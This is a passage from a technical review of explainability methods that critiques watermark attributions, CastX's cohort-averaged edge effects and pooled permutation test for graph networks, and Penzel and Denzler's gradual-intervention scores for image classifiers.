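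Reversing the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white instead of black, barely affected the networks' AUROC. But under Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Clark and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to raw pixel values. For Gradient SHAP, the choice of baseline offers a more specific explanation. The method compared each photograph with a baseline of all zeros, so the reversal changed that baseline from black to white, which is much closer to the colour of a light watermark.

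### Averaging over a cohort of graphs

In *CastX* (2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues argue that the effect of removing an edge from a single graph is too unstable to trust. Their example is a molecule that a graph network classifies as mutagenic (DNA-damaging). Removing one carbon-carbon bond from this molecule has an effect of 0.35, but the average effect over a cohort of similar graphs is 0.03 (p = 0.5), so they drop the bond from the explanation. They regard this as correct because chemists attribute the mutagenicity to the molecule's nitro groups.

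CastX makes the cohort by randomly adding and removing edges in the original molecule. A reinforcement-learning agent then deletes edges one at a time and is rewarded for deletions that have little average effect across the cohort and preserve the predicted class. Finally, CastX uses a permutation test to decide whether to keep each remaining edge. In one molecule, the test supported deleting four bonds, with p-values from 0.12 to 0.78. The next bond had a p-value of 0.076, below the threshold of 0.1, so pruning stopped.

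With fixed weights, 0.35 is the exact effect of removing the bond from this molecule, and the cohort average doesn't measure that effect. The differences between graphs are real responses of the network, although Yu and colleagues treat them as noise around a shared pattern and prove that averaging reduces the variance. The average could be near zero because the bond raises the output in some variants and lowers it in others, just as Cara's own effect in the blood-pressure trial was +5 when the average was −10. The cohort average is useful for checking whether an effect survives small changes to the molecule. We can't use the chemistry to decide which number describes the network, since a network may rely on bonds that have nothing to do with mutagenicity.

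The permutation test has a separate problem. Each graph supplies two outcomes, one with the edge and one without. CastX pools all the outcomes, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often the group means differ by at least as much as the real ones. This ignores which outcomes came from the same graph. Suppose five graphs give these responses:

| Graph | With the edge | Without it |
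|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Removing the edge lowers the output by 0.05 in all five graphs. The pooled test gives p = 0.83 because the differences between graphs are much larger than the effect. A paired test randomly swaps the two outcomes within each graph. Only 2 of the 32 possible combinations of swaps give an average difference as large as 0.05 in either direction, so p = 0.06 and the edge would stay.

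Because variants of one molecule tend to have similar responses with and without an edge, pooling will usually make the test too cautious. CastX deletes every edge without a significant effect, so it will then delete edges that matter. A p-value of 0.5 doesn't show that an effect is zero. The p-value also depends on the number of variants, which the analyst chooses. With enough variants, an average effect of 0.03 would be significant even in a paired test, if it were real.

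CastX's explanations preserved the network's predictions slightly better than those of a version that used individual effects. On the molecules, average accuracy across explanation sizes was 0.95 for CastX and 0.93 for the other version, and CastX's advantage on two other datasets was 0.03 and 0.02. This supports using the cohort average to find compact subgraphs, but doesn't test whether it predicts the effect of removing a particular edge.

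### Gradual interventions

Comparing two versions of an input can miss changes in the prediction between them. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) give the example of a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might predict that the person is older when the hair is grey but young again when it is white, since some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would suggest that hair colour has no effect.

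Their method uses an image-editing model to change one property, such as fur colour, in small steps. It runs the classifier at every step and averages the absolute rate of change:

(1/K) × Σ |change in output per step|

where K is the number of steps. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. A permutation test then shuffles the outputs 10,000 times to check whether they depend systematically on the property, with a significance level of 0.01.

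They trained one classifier on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. For a photograph of a light-furred dog, the scores were:

| Training data | Darkening the fur | Darkening the background | Did darker fur change the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | Yes |
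| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | Yes |

All six effects were statistically significant, even the one of 0.00006, because the test detects systematic trends however small. If an output rises from 0.500 to 0.510 in ten equal steps, only two of the roughly 40 million possible orders of those 11 values are that smooth. Significance is therefore weak evidence that an effect is important, and here even the score doesn't clearly separate the classifiers that changed their prediction from the one that didn't.

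Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with six attribution methods at predicting whether an edit would change a classifier's output. For the two biased classifiers, their score was right 82% to 84% of the time, and the other methods 57% to 68%. For the ordinary classifier, all the methods were about 85% accurate. But they calculated their score from the classifier's responses to the same edits, so this isn't a held-out test. It mainly shows that measuring an effect directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, works better than inferring it from changes in an attribution map. They could test prediction by computing the score from some of the steps and using it to predict the response to the others, or to edits made with a different tool.

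The editing model is also a replacement rule, and it can change more than the property named in the instruction. Penzel and Denzler report some failed edits and note that users can inspect the images. They also tried interventions that don't need a generator. In one, they photographed toy animals on a turntable to test how orientation affects CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's match with the correct animal was best from the side and worst from the front or back.
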